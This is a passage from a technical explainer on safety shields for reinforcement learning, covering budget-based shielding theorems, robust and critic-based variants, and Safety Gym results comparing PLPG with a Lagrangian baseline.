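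- The average of the next budgets, weighted by how likely each next state is, cannot exceed the current budget.
- No state's budget can be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

In the coin example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, or 0.5 to each. A budget of 0.5 in a room lets it choose the fatal action up to half the time. Every policy with an acceptable risk corresponds to some division of the budget. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which concerns agents that reveal only their current choice.

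The main theorem is that an agent trained behind this shield reaches a bad state with probability at most $p$, the initial budget, both during training and afterwards. The theorem requires a finite MDP, known transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, and an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk in each state, with the initial state's bound no more than $p$. Value iteration, the usual method for computing these risks, approaches them from below, so stopping it early could make the shield too lax. The software therefore uses a variant that also computes upper bounds.

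A second theorem shows that if the shield uses the exact smallest risks, the best policy with the shield has the highest return of all policies that meet the limit. If the shield uses upper bounds that approach the exact risks, the best policy's return approaches that highest return, provided some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

The largest test was a Pacman game with one ghost on a 15-by-19 grid. The safety model had more than 100,000 states even though it ignored the coins. The agent had to avoid the ghost with probability 0.99 over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and it met this requirement throughout training. If the risk were the same at every step, the requirement would allow about one death per 100,000 steps. In the Leuven version with one ghost, PLPG died about once every 130 steps. The games have different maps and rules, so these figures don't compare the methods fairly, but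 they give some idea of how much a full model can help.

In two games where the direct route to the goal passed through lava, the shielded agent's caution made it take much longer to learn than an unshielded agent, which went straight ahead.

### When the probabilities come from data

The budget method needs transition probabilities that a designer rarely has. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply the budget rules to the worst-case probabilities within intervals estimated from sampled data. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, the agent's risk stays below the limit. The experiments used intervals with at least a 95% chance of containing them all.

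The theorem also requires a finite model of the safety-relevant states. Samples alone can never prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition.

This confidence requires a lot of data. Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the agent has tried an action 100 times without slipping. The shield must still allow for a slip probability of up to 10%, according to the interval formula. After 10,000 tries without a slip, this upper bound falls to 0.1%. In one slippery Pacman game, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

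Shields that treated the estimates as exact often exceeded the limit when samples were scarce. The interval-based shields stayed within the limit in the tests, but each measurement used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. That is too few to confirm a risk as low as 1%, so the theorem is the main reason for confidence in the shields.

### Continuous control with a learned critic

The shields described so far need a finite set of states. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the budget idea to robots with continuous states and actions. Its algorithm, ProSh, has no model of the environment and instead learns a *backup critic*, a network that estimates the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action. If the agent's proposed actions would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the action with the lowest estimated cost to stay within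 it.

The budget now limits the expected total cost, with later costs discounted by a factor $\gamma_c$ per step. Their first theorem bounds this cost for an agent that starts with a budget $x_0$:

$$\text{expected cost} \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1 - \gamma_c}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The theorem assumes that the policy obeys the shield's rules and that the initial budget covers the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the extra term is 200 times the error, so an error of 0.05 would double a budget of 10. The designer cannot calculate the bound in practice, because nobody knows a neural network's largest error over a continuous space. The theorem still shows how the agent's safety depends on the critic's error, and the extra term vanishes if the critic becomes exact. A separate result on achieving the best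 possible reward covers only deterministic environments.

A limit on expected discounted cost also differs from a limit on the probability of an accident. With the same discount, an accident with a cost of 1 that is certain to happen at step 300 adds only 0.05 to the total.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. In two tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In two that required driving in a circle, it did so after a short initial period. In two that required reaching a goal among hazards, its average cost was mostly below the limit, but it earned less reward than some of the less safe methods.

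### The PLPG penalty in robot navigation

Goodall and Belardinelli propose another approach to continuous control, *approximate model-based shielding*. The agent learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the environment will develop. Before each action, the shield uses this model to simulate many possible futures and calculates the share that contain a violation within the next $n$ steps. If the share is too high, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

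Under their main theorem for a learned model, this estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1 - \delta$ if the shield simulates at least $(2/\epsilon^2)\ln(2/\delta)$ futures. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is a manageable 738. The theorem also requires the model's predictions in every state to differ from reality by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$, where $n$ is the horizon. With the same error and a horizon of 20 steps, this limit is 0.0000125. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this assumption is strong and may require the agent to have explored the whole environment. Even an accurate estimate protects the agent only if the backup policy has learned to avoid danger.

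They compared three ways of giving the main policy safety information during training. The first subtracts a penalty for expected future violations, the second adapts PLPG, and the third reduces the influence of simulated futures that end in a violation. The adapted PLPG has no ProbLog program. It uses learned critics to estimate safety over several steps, and uses the ratio of action safety to policy safety to scale the returns. The printed formula gives riskier actions a larger factor, which is the opposite of the stated aim, probably because a minus sign is missing.

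All three versions kept the shield. The baseline used the same kind of world model with a Lagrangian penalty and no shield. The tasks come from Safety Gym, where a simulated robot must use camera images to reach a goal among hazards. The table shows Goodall and Belardinelli's results as final return and total violations, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task and training frames | Shield + simple penalty | Shield + PLPG | Shield + third method | Lagrangian, no shield |
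|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million | 17.3 / 9,354 | 17.8 / 13,937 | 18.2 / 10,766 | 19.2 / 24,996 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million | 10.6 / 29,720 | 10.3 / 30,673 | 9.2 / 30,839 | 15.8 / 52,157 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million | 8.9 / 11,423 | 5.9 / 13,236 | 6.0 / 14,500 | 11.2 / 28,639 |
| PointGoal1, 10 million | 16.6 / 19,039 | 19.5 / 17,049 | 18.7 / 18,320 | 19.7 / 46,153 |

The PLPG version had 41% to 63% fewer violations than the baseline, but its return was also lower, about half the baseline's in CarGoal1. In the shorter runs, the simple penalty led to fewer violations than PLPG in every task. PLPG had the fewest violations and the best return of the three shielded agents only in the longest run, and its confidence intervals overlap with those of the other two. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that PLPG and the third method are more stable over long runs, although they tested this in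 only one task.

These results are only weak evidence about probabilistic logic shields, because the world-model shield was always on and no agent used safety rules. They do show that an agent's behaviour in training can differ greatly from the behaviour a theorem describes. In the first row, the PLPG agent had a violation about once every 72 frames.

### What a full model buys

A shield can limit the risk of the whole run if the designer has a correct model of the environment. Such a model is realistic for a warehouse with a fixed floor plan or a machine with a few well-understood states. Nobody can list the states for a car with a camera on a public road, let alone their transition probabilities, but a designer can still specify that driving into an obstacle is dangerous.

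*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* likewise presents the need for a complete model as the drawback of long-term guarantees. But Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the Leuven method still assumes a suitable description of safety with known probabilities.

A ProbLog shield would come closer to bounding risk if the designer set a maximum risk per step, $r$, and made the agent take the safest action whenever the reweighted policy's risk exceeded $r$. The total risk over $T$ steps would then be at most $Tr$, under two conditions.

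The first is that the estimates are very precise. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1% requires an $r$ of 0.00001, and sensors that are 99% accurate cannot provide estimates that precise.

The second condition is that every state the agent can reach has an action with a risk of at most $r$. Whether this holds depends on where actions lead, which a one-step program does not describe. Model-based shields establish the condition by computation. Sometimes the designer can establish it without a full model, as in the basic version of Stars, where staying put is always safe. In Pacman, staying still does not protect the agent from a ghost, so the designer would need a model of how the ghosts move.
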